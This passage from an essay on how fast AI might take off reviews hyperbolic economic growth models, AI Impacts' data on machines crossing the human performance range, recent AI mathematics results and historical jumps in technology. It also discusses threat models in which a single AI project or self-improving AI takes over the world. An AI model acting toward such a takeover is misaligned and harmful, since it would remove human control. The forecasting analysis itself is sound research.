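Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, attributed the acceleration to feedback between population and technology. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and an idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. For most of history, better technology also let the world support more people, without making them much richer. The additional people then produced more ideas, which supported further population growth.

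In Kremer's simplest model, each person is equally likely to invent something, whatever the size of the population. If p is the population, A is the level of technology and g is each person's research productivity, then:

growth rate of A = g × p

Kremer assumed that population rises with technology until income per person is back at subsistence level. This makes the growth rate of population proportional to the growth rate of technology, which gives:

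growth rate of p = constant × p

Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, as in the 1960 forecast. In Kremer's table of estimates, population growth rises from about 0.0003% a year in one million BC to 0.06% just after AD 1 and 2% in the 1960s.

Many explanations could fit a single rising series, so Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those that started with more people grew faster in both technology and population. This is better evidence for his mechanism than the series is, though there are only a handful of such societies.

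The loop broke when people grew richer and had fewer children. Women averaged about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. One explanation, which Roodman adopts from the economist Oded Galor, is that advancing technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Better technology still raised output, but this no longer led to faster population growth.

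### Roodman's forecast from world output

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, modelled total output instead of population. If y is world output, the core of his model is:

growth rate of y = s × yᴮ

Here s is a constant, and 1 + B corresponds to the growth exponent in Bostrom's equation, so any B above zero leads to a singularity. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

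Roodman also added random shocks at every moment. An early plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes all later growth, so the model produces a range of possible dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Within the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

Roodman treats the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that would matter by then, such as limited natural resources. In one of his simulations, the economy uses up its resources as growth explodes, and output crashes to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

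The tiny chance of avoiding an explosion also depends on the model being right, and Roodman's own tests show that it is missing something. Output was higher than the model predicted in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 it has ranked lower and lower within the model's predicted range. Independent random shocks would be unlikely to produce such long runs in one direction.

Without the shocks, on a curve with B at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, the world economy would have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. Actual growth averaged under 4% a year between 2000 and 2019. In Roodman's model, growth depends only on the size of the economy, so the slow growth of recent decades affects the forecast only through that size and the fitted constants. The median date therefore depends on something returning growth to the long-run curve almost immediately.

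### How AI workers could restore the loop

AI is the most obvious candidate. If it could do people's jobs, a richer economy could add workers directly by building more chips and running more copies. Some of those copies would do research, which would raise output further and pay for still more chips. Rising incomes would not slow this loop the way they slowed population growth by lowering birth rates.

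Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can substitute well enough for human labour. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software, and researchers now apply similar equations to AI research itself.

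*The limits to explosive growth*, published by the think tank FAI, objects that the explosion depends on a "knife-edge" assumption. Once AI replaces labour, output depends only on things people can accumulate, such as machines. If the returns to accumulating them diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows, but if they increase slightly, output goes to infinity. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that merely assumes what those returns are.

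Steady growth also requires a delicate balance. In Roodman's general model, where output affects every input, growth is almost never constant. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. So the equations alone don't justify treating steady growth as the default. How an AI economy would grow depends on how large the returns are, and ancient population figures contain little information about that.

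### Doubts about the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the ancient figures are too unreliable to show hyperbolic growth. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepted that growth rose greatly around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued a long trend, and he thought a one-off change fitted the data at least as well.

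Garfinkel also estimated the equivalent of B from population figures up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. Roodman replied that much of the criticism was aimed at Kremer's value of B = 1, whereas any value above zero leads to infinity in a finite time. He's right about the mathematics, but Garfinkel's range doesn't establish that B was above zero before 1700.

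Christiano replied that constant growth before the Industrial Revolution was hard to reconcile with what is known about early populations. Kremer's table, for example, lists 170 million people in AD 1 and 610 million in 1700. If the population had grown at that rate since 10,000 BC, it would have started at only about 90,000, but the table gives four million. If the figures are right, growth must have sped up at some point between 10,000 BC and 1700.

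Christiano conceded that this argument is sensitive to the estimate for AD 1. If the true population then was 340 million, the same calculation gives about 11 million people in 10,000 BC, and the acceleration disappears. An error that large is quite possible, since Roodman used uncertainty ranges of plus or minus 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

Roodman checked whether errors in the old figures would change his forecast. When he raised or lowered all of them together, changing the oldest the most, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that the forecast is robust to errors that all run in the same direction. He didn't test a mix of figures that are too high and too low, which could create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

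The evidence for Hanson's hunting mode is even weaker. He replaced De Long's oldest figures with two newer population estimates, and Roodman found problems with both. One was a genetic estimate of how many people in a breeding population left modern descendants, which could be far below the number alive at the time. The other was half a million people, but multiplying the land area by the population density in the original source gives 9.65 million. This leaves the Industrial Revolution as the only speed-up that anyone has measured reasonably well.

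Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about what to believe when the data are inconclusive. Christiano thought the starting assumption should favour a single process with random ups and downs, because it needs fewer parameters than a series of separate growth modes. Garfinkel thought hunting, farming and industrial economies worked too differently for one equation to describe them all. Farming economies grew mainly by clearing land, spreading crops and making piecemeal improvements, while industrial ones had fossil fuels and organised research.

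Garfinkel's view weakens the case for another acceleration, because a one-off change gives little reason to expect a second. But if growth can jump when its underlying causes change, AI could still cause another jump. Roodman accepted that growth might come in separate bursts, and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. Christiano concluded only "maybe, maybe not" from the history, but he considered this a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the last few decades.

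### A fast change across the whole economy

If growth accelerates again, both readings of history suggest the change would take years, making it much quicker than the farming or industrial revolutions. In Hanson's example it takes about six years. On a smooth curve with Roodman's value of B, a four-year doubling of output would start about nine and a half years before the first one-year doubling starts, and end more than five years before it. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

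These figures describe world output, which could lag behind AI's capabilities. Economic history can't show how large this gap would be, because earlier transitions had no separate measure of machine intelligence to compare with output.

The history also gives little support to the idea that one project would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson notes that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, but nearly always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them. In rare cases a faster process has transformed the economy around it, and even then many producers took part. Hanson drew on this history when he argued with Yudkowsky about whether a single AI project could take over.

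Christiano described how such a change might look with AI. In his example, an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to yearly growth, and about ten a year or two later. The rest of the world would see the acceleration in economic statistics before the automated part became dominant.

The next growth mode might not have generations to spread, as farming and industry did. If output doubled every 2.3 weeks, as in Hanson's example, a producer with a three-month lead would be about 50 times larger than an otherwise identical rival. Most of the new output could then belong to whoever started first, even if the economy as a whole followed Hanson's curve.

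## How long machines took to pass through the human range

Unlike growth statistics, game ratings and test scores measure machine intelligence, at least for single tasks. Forecasters can use these ratings and scores to check Yudkowsky's claim that AI might pass through the human range in about a month.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, gathered several such records in 2020. For each task, its researchers chose performance levels to represent a human beginner and the best human, then looked up when the best machine passed each. The time between the two dates is how long AI took to cross the human range. The researchers also noted how long machines took to reach beginner level after the first attempt, and how long machines kept improving after passing the best human.

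### Games and images

Chess has the longest record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at an Elo rating of 800 and the best human at 2882, Magnus Carlsen's peak. The first complete chess program, written around 1957, played at roughly 800. The program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, so the crossing took 49 years. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558.

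On these figures, programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year after passing the best human, so the pace hardly changed.

The early ratings are unreliable. The rating of 800 comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. The end date is also debatable, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. One match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall, but using 1997 as the end date would shorten the crossing to 40 years.

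The table gives the same three intervals for six more tasks. The poker dates come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that used AI Impacts' template, and the rest come from AI Impacts.

| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to best human | Progress beyond, by 2020 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | 49 years (1957–2006) | At least 14 years | Unsourced early ratings |
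| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years (before 1987–2017) | At least 3 years | Unknown date for beginner level |
| Draughts | About 4 years | About 38 years (1956–1994) | 13 years, until perfect play | Only drew with the best player |
| Poker (limit hold 'em) | Over 14 years, to above average | 18 years (1997–2015), from above average | None, since play was near perfect | No beginner mark |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 21 years (1998–2018), to high professional | At least 2 years | Ends below the best human |
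| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | At least 5 years | Very few people tested |
| Diabetic retinopathy (eye disease) | First system was already near expert | 20 years (1996–2016), from near expert to expert | Not measured | No beginner mark |

For Go, the date when programs finished crossing the human range is much more certain than the date when they started. Grace (2020) dates the first program to 1968 in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, but could only say that programs were better than beginners by 1987, because early ones rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. The crossing ended in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, so it could have taken up to 49 years. A version released that October won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat Ke.

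For draughts, both the start and end dates are uncertain. The start date rests partly on a 1956 television demonstration of a program whose strength is unclear. The end date is uncertain because the program Chinook never beat Marion Tinsley, the best player in history. They drew six games in 1994 before he withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes its data as somewhat unreliable, but even with the latest plausible start date, machines took at least 33 years to cross the human range.

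The StarCraft figure is weaker. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) starts with programs for the original 1998 game and ends with DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the sequel, StarCraft II. AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's standings, so it had not clearly passed the best players. Many observers also complained that it won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa mostly agreed in an earlier article, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). If AI were limited to human speed, the end date could be later.

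In poker, the length of time depends on what counts as superhuman. The program Loki played better than average in 1997, and Cepheus was effectively unbeatable at limit hold 'em by 2015, which gives 18 years. But an earlier program, Polaris, had already beaten a team of six professionals. Counting that win as superhuman would shorten the time to about ten years.

ImageNet is the only task in the table that AI crossed in a few years, and its human benchmarks rest on the least data. The task allows five guesses at what each photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner level at the median score of five people, its own researchers and their friends, which was an error rate of 19%. It took the best human level from one trained annotator, who labelled 1,500 images with an error rate of 5.1%. Machines had an error rate of 15.3%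 in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. Hardly anyone labels ImageNet photographs for fun, so nobody knows how well a very talented person could do. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats 5.1% as average human performance and requires half that error rate for superhuman performance, but it still finds that the crossing took only four years, from 2013 to 2017.

The eye-disease example covers only the top of the human range. In 1996 the first algorithm caught 88% of diseased cases and correctly cleared 84% of healthy ones, while ophthalmologists averaged 82% and 95%. Google's system matched experts in 2016. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, describes this as about ten years, but 1996 and 2016 are twenty years apart. Many algorithms still trail the best laboratory results. The trade journal Retinal Physician reports a test of seven algorithms on 311,604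 images from American veterans. They caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

### Mathematics

AI moved through the upper part of the human range in mathematics much faster. In July 2024, Google's AI reached the silver-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for students under 20. It solved four problems over two to three days (The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026). *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal result. In July 2026, models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants did.

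Research problems are much harder than olympiad problems, which have known solutions that a student can find in a few hours. In February 2026 mathematicians set AI ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). The overall results were mixed, and Howlett concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians (*First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, 2026).

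Three months later, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous open problem. Ten more solutions followed in August, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covered them in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

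On 5 September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. They proved that a fluid starting at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once and found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI also produced a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof AI had found so far.

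In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. According to Mowshowitz, they included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems.

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked the company's model Claude to attempt it. Claude failed, but it raised the proven lower bound on the proportion of zeros of the Riemann zeta function that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof.

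On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes as an important stepping stone. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified the proof the next day.

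### From strong student to beyond the experts

AI took 26 months to go from an olympiad silver medal to the Navier–Stokes proof, and 28 months to reach the Riemann hypothesis. Measured from the gold-medal results, the gaps were about 14 and 16 months.

Chess programs took far longer to make a similar climb. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with a program rated 1631 in 1984, slightly better than an average player, and puts the point at which programs passed the best humans in 2005, 21 years later. An olympiad medallist is much further above average than a 1631-rated player, so a fairer starting point is a rating of 2200, roughly professional level. If ratings rose steadily from 1984 until Rybka's 2902 in 2006, programs reached 2200 in about 1994 and took another 12 years to pass the best human, more than five times as long as the climb in mathematics.

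The end points in chess and mathematics aren't quite equivalent. A chess program that has passed the best human will beat everyone at the whole game. AI has proved things that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but this doesn't show that it is better at choosing questions, building theories or explaining ideas. AI also left 410 of the top 500 open problems unsolved, though no human mathematician could have solved the other 90 so quickly.

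People also helped. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude overtook him only near the end. OpenAI's staff did less of the mathematics on Navier–Stokes, but they chose the problem, moved agents onto it after the agents had solved a related one, and had another AI pass the most useful ideas between groups. Navier–Stokes is therefore the better end point for measuring what AI can do with little expert guidance.

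There is no good date for when machines reached the beginner end of the human range in mathematics, because programs in the 1950s could prove theorems in formal logic but could not solve ordinary school problems written in English. Crossing the range therefore took anywhere from a few years, counting from the first language models that could solve such problems, to seventy, counting from the 1950s programs.

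### Whether the human range is narrow

Even the quickest of these crossings took years rather than a month or so. ImageNet took three years, and the upper part of the range in mathematics took a little over two. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also considers the quiz show Jeopardy!, where IBM's Watson went from the level of a weaker champion to beyond the best in two or three years. AI Impacts guessed that crossing the whole range in Jeopardy! would have taken at least a decade, and concluded that machines usually take decades to get from poor to excellent human performance.

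This is good evidence against a month-long crossing if AI keeps improving as it did in those cases. But Bostrom also claimed that AI will take less time to get from the village idiot's level to far beyond any human than it took to reach the village idiot's level, and games are a bad test of that. Animals can't play chess, and a program that knows the rules and looks a move or two ahead is already about as good as a human beginner, so there is almost no range of skill below the human one. For many games, the time from first attempt to beginner level would be close to zero even if getting from a mouse's intelligence to a human's were extremely hard.

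Vision is a better test because animals have it too. Image classifiers took more than 14 years to match untrained people and another three to match a trained person. In mathematics, nearly seventy years passed between the first theorem-proving programs and the olympiad silver medal, but machines passed the experts a little over two years later. Both cases fit Bostrom's comparison fairly well, although neither reaches the strong superintelligence at which his takeoff ends.

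It is tempting to measure the width of the human range directly, but the answer depends on the scale:

- **Elo ratings.** The gap between a chess beginner and Carlsen is 2,082 points, which corresponds to odds of about 160,000 to one.
- **Accuracy.** The gap between an untrained and a trained person on ImageNet is only 14 percentage points, but the trained person makes almost four times fewer mistakes.
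- **Task length.** An olympiad contestant has an average of 90 minutes per problem. A research problem that takes a mathematician a working year is more than a thousand times longer.

Studies of people give equally mixed results. The writer Gwern cites 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler, who compared the best and worst of a thousand people on many abilities, including running, and found that the best were often only two or three times better. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Measuring in calendar time avoids this problem, because chess programs took about half a century to get from one mark to the other whether their skill is expressed in Elo ratings or in odds.

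AI Impacts also argued against inferring much from how similar human brains are. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in intelligence even if human brains were extremely hard to improve. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding one would make it better. This weakens Bensinger's argument that engineers should be able to outdo the genetic recombination that produced Einstein, because if Einstein mostly had fewer harmful mutations than other people, we could learn little from his brain about how to build a better one.

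### Whether the old crossing times still apply

The sample includes only tasks on which machines eventually succeeded, which makes AI look faster than it was. It leaves out handling objects, for example, where AI Impacts thought robots were still at the slow and fumbling end of the human range and did not expect them to reach normal human ability soon. On the other hand, AI Impacts had not investigated arithmetic, where machines may have crossed the range very quickly. Researchers also started on board games when computers had very little power, which probably made those crossings unusually long.

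Mathematics could have had a similar problem, since people might notice only the famous problems that happened to suit AI. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky calling it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

The cases in the table are also not all independent. The crossings in Go, StarCraft, ImageNet and eye disease all ended between 2015 and 2018, after researchers had learned to train large neural networks, so those four end dates are partly the result of a single advance in method.

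Limited spending explains some of the slow progress in older cases. Deep Blue, a specialised supercomputer with custom chips, beat Kasparov eight or nine years before programs on ordinary computers passed the best humans. A rich company could therefore buy a lead of several years, but machines would still have taken about four decades to pass through the human range. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that faster hardware accounts for 30–50% of recent progress in chess ratings and better algorithms for the rest. A company with a large budget can buy hardware immediately, but someone still has to find the algorithms.

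It is harder to tell how much money mattered in mathematics. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, the chunks of text that language models produce. Claude wrote 31 million in its summer attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, about one four-thousandth as many. Some of the difference between failure in August and success in September may have come from spending rather than ability. But spending can't explain everything, because OpenAI's October solutions took only three hours of computation per problem on average on its Pro service.

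Another difference is that the older systems each did one thing. AlphaGo couldn't label photographs, so every new task needed its own research programme. DeepMind's AlphaZero was more general. It learned chess by playing against itself and passed through the whole human range within hours. The post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* excludes those hours from its measure of how long AI took to cross the range, because the first chess programs had reached a low human level decades earlier. This is right for measuring a field's progress, since DeepMind needed those decades of research before it could build AlphaZero. But the author also suggests that the hours of self-play might be more relevant to forecasting when very powerful AI will arrive. If one general system can learn new skills this quickly, it could cross the human range in many tasks almost at once, even if researchers took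 decades to build it.

The models behind the mathematical results are much more general than AlphaZero, but their success may not carry over evenly to other work. Understanding AI suggests that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Unlike a wedding plan, a proof can be checked by a computer, which lets a model test its attempts and gives developers a reliable signal to train on. Yudkowsky expected the same methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

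If he is right, the older crossings lacked the mechanism that matters most for takeoff. A stronger chess program doesn't help anyone write the next one, so there was no feedback loop as programs crossed the human range, and their steady climb of 40 to 50 points a year is unsurprising. AI Impacts acknowledged that its crossing times would be a poor guide if AI began improving itself. It is unclear whether the mathematical results already reflect such a loop. AI may have helped to build the models, but they also had far more investment and computing power than chess programs did.

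The game cases are therefore better evidence about how AI improves when people do the research than about how it improves when AI does it. Mathematics deserves more weight in forecasting takeoff because it involves general models and resembles part of AI research, but it is only one field, chosen partly because its answers are easy to check.

### What would make the sample more informative

The most useful addition would be a set of tasks that researchers choose before knowing how AI will do. The tasks could come from a broad list of jobs and include work that is hard to check, such as running experiments, managing people or writing a good book. Any tasks on which AI still hasn't crossed the human range after ten years should stay in the sample, recorded as taking at least ten years.

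Each task would also need better measures of human performance. A random sample of adults and several of the best specialists could do the task under the same conditions as the AI, including time limits and tools. A few friends and a single annotator are not an adequate sample. If researchers kept old models and retested them, they could determine accurately when AI reached beginner level, which nobody can now do for most early Go or poker programs.

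Researchers should record spending and computing power alongside the dates, and test each new model at several fixed budgets. This would help show how much of an improvement came from a better model and how much from higher spending. They could also estimate how much AI contributed to the work on each model. If crossing times got shorter mainly where AI had contributed more, it would suggest that feedback was responsible, although investment would probably have risen at the same time.

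A fixed list of unsolved problems would help measure AI's progress in mathematics. The research group Epoch AI has made one from 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős, chosen with the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre by August 2026. Because the list is fixed, the problems AI fails to solve count as much as those it solves, and each new model can attempt all of them. The list still won't show when AI reached the lower end of the human range, but it could show whether progress beyond the best mathematicians continues at the pace of autumn 2026 or slows once AI has solved the problems that suit it best.

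## Whether powerful technologies arrive in jumps

Chess programs improved steadily for half a century, but one example can't rule out a sudden leap from well below human ability to far above it. AI Impacts therefore looked at technology in general to see how often a single advance puts a field decades or centuries ahead of its earlier trend.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the price of books. The researchers started with around 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, which they gathered by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching online for graphs with sudden rises. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that this method skews the sample heavily towards jumps.

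They measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate, in five years, so the jump came 95 years early. For exponential trends, they used the past growth rate instead.

AI Impacts counted 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, in 20 of the 38 trends, and 39 were jumps of at least a century of progress. But many old records are so sparse that a new point can land far above the trend by chance. The researchers called a jump robust only if it clearly departed from a well-established trend. Only 14 jumps were both robust and at least a century in size, and ten events caused them.

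Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress. The trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in labelling ImageNet photographs up to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the yearly contest.

This is weaker evidence for a smooth takeoff than it seems, because a jump equal to ten years of progress is very large in a field that moves quickly. Chess programs gained about 45 rating points a year, so a ten-year jump would have been 450 points, enough to score about 93% against the previous best program. On ImageNet, machines crossed the whole human range in three years. A three-year jump could have skipped that range, and the study would not have counted it.

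### A bomb and a ship

Nuclear weapons produced one of the clearest jumps. Before them, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to roughly twice as powerful. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive of 1945 at 4,500 times as powerful as TNT and the best of 1960 at five million times. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the 1945 jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other ways of drawing the earlier trend.

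Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so the first working nuclear bomb was bound to be far ahead of earlier explosives. Heavy spending also contributed to the jump. Physicists mostly came to think a bomb was plausible from about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on building some. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the government may have spent so much because it could already foresee the jump.

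Nuclear weapons brought no such jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, building one more bomb of the 1945 type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. Spreading the development costs over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that cost-effectiveness may not have jumped because people search hardest for improvements on the measures they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones.

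Cost was hardly the most important measure in 1945, though, because one aircraft could now destroy a city, whatever the price per ton. Costs eventually fell a long way, and an American plan from 2013 implied about $400 a ton.

The passenger ship SS Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was mainly a jump in size. It was about six times as large by volume as any other ship then afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* had no long record of civilian ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. The Great Eastern's tonnage was 416 years ahead of the warships' long-run exponential trend. Using only their growth since 1804, which was faster, would roughly halve that lead.

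A hyperbola fits the warships even better, and it reaches infinity in about 1869. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern's lead falls from 416 years to 11, the most that any ship launched in 1858 could have, whatever its size. Real ships soon fell below the curve, and nobody built a longer ship than the Great Eastern until 1899.

The ship had several new features, including a double iron hull, but AI Impacts attributes its size partly to poor financial judgment. Its owners expected to make $700,000 from the first voyage to America but took in only $120,000. A determined backer can therefore push one measure far ahead of its trend without changing much else. An AI company could train a model far larger than anyone else's and find that it was only slightly more useful.

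### Turning the counts into a base rate

On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, so a given trend has about a 1% chance of having one in any decade.

The chance that a jump would carry AI past human level matters more for takeoff, and it is higher because a single jump spans a wide range of performance. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend, so a level of performance picked at random had about a 14% chance of falling inside one.

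That figure is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. It also comes from very few independent cases, since four of the ten events set records for getting people, messages or weapons across the Atlantic.

The number of jumps also varied greatly with the type of measure. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps worth at least ten years of progress. Trends closer to the whole purpose of a product, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged only 0.3, though there were just six such trends. General intelligence is more like the second kind of measure, which supports a starting probability somewhat below 14% for a leap at human level worth a century of progress. The counts can't be used to estimate the probability of the much smaller leaps that could still shorten a takeoff.

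### Hanson's many small tools

In his 2014 reply to Bostrom's book, Hanson objected that intelligence consists of many separate skills, which is a reason to expect few jumps in AI. In his view, people and computers perform mental tasks by combining many separate tools, or modules. A system good at most tasks would need thousands of good modules, and he thought that was far more innovation than one project could produce, even one as big as the Manhattan Project.

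Robin Hanson compared Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry alone, then waves it about in the town square and commands everyone to bow down. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

Hanson also argued that a leading project would struggle to keep its lead. Software teams usually sell access to their improvements, which pays for more research but lets others build on them. A project that kept its improvements secret would lose that income. He added that in nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference.

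Language models are evidence against the first part of this argument. Most of them use one basic design, the transformer, and a single model can translate, write programs and prove theorems without a separate module for each. Hanson's view on concentration fits the evidence better, since the recent milestones in mathematics came from five different companies.

His reply leaves the length of takeoff open, since his own growth model has the whole economy doubling every few weeks.

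### Christiano's slightly worse AI

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate in 2018 with his essay "Takeoff speeds", in which he revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

Christiano's basic argument is that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will usually build it first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still be nearly as useful, so he expects the world to change enormously before superintelligence arrives.

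Christiano argued that investors seeking profit would keep AI progress from jumping. Suppose someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the economy, because its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months. On this argument, progress jumps only if nobody takes such opportunities, or if the slightly worse AI is useless.

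For this reason, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. When he wrote the essay, he gave about a 30% chance that this would not happen. In a later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised the figure to 40–50%, although most of the increase came from cases that would only just miss this definition. He gave a truly abrupt leap a less than 10% chance.

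A simple model in the same comment shows how easily takeoff could fail to be smooth. In the model, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as people do, because AI output then goes from 100% to 300% of human output. AI produced almost nothing four years earlier, so total output has almost doubled over those four years, and any growth in human output makes it a full doubling.

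If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as people. Total output has then grown by only about 50% over the previous four years, plus whatever people added, so Christiano's test fails even though output never jumped. The test therefore measures how fast AI's economic contribution grows as well as whether it grows smoothly. Christiano expected the real transition to be slower than in this model, because people and AI produce more together than they would separately.

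### Yudkowsky's case for sudden effects

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length in writing. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version of a technology almost always comes first, but objected that this version often has far less than a proportionate effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions.

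One reason a technology might arrive in a jump is that a feedback process can depend on a threshold. If every 1,000 neutrons in a nuclear reactor lead to 999 in the next generation, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. If they lead to 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI could behave like this, so "mediocre" self-improvement might come only a month before the explosive kind. Grace points out that this threshold is unrelated to the jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons made, which came from the energy in the fuel.

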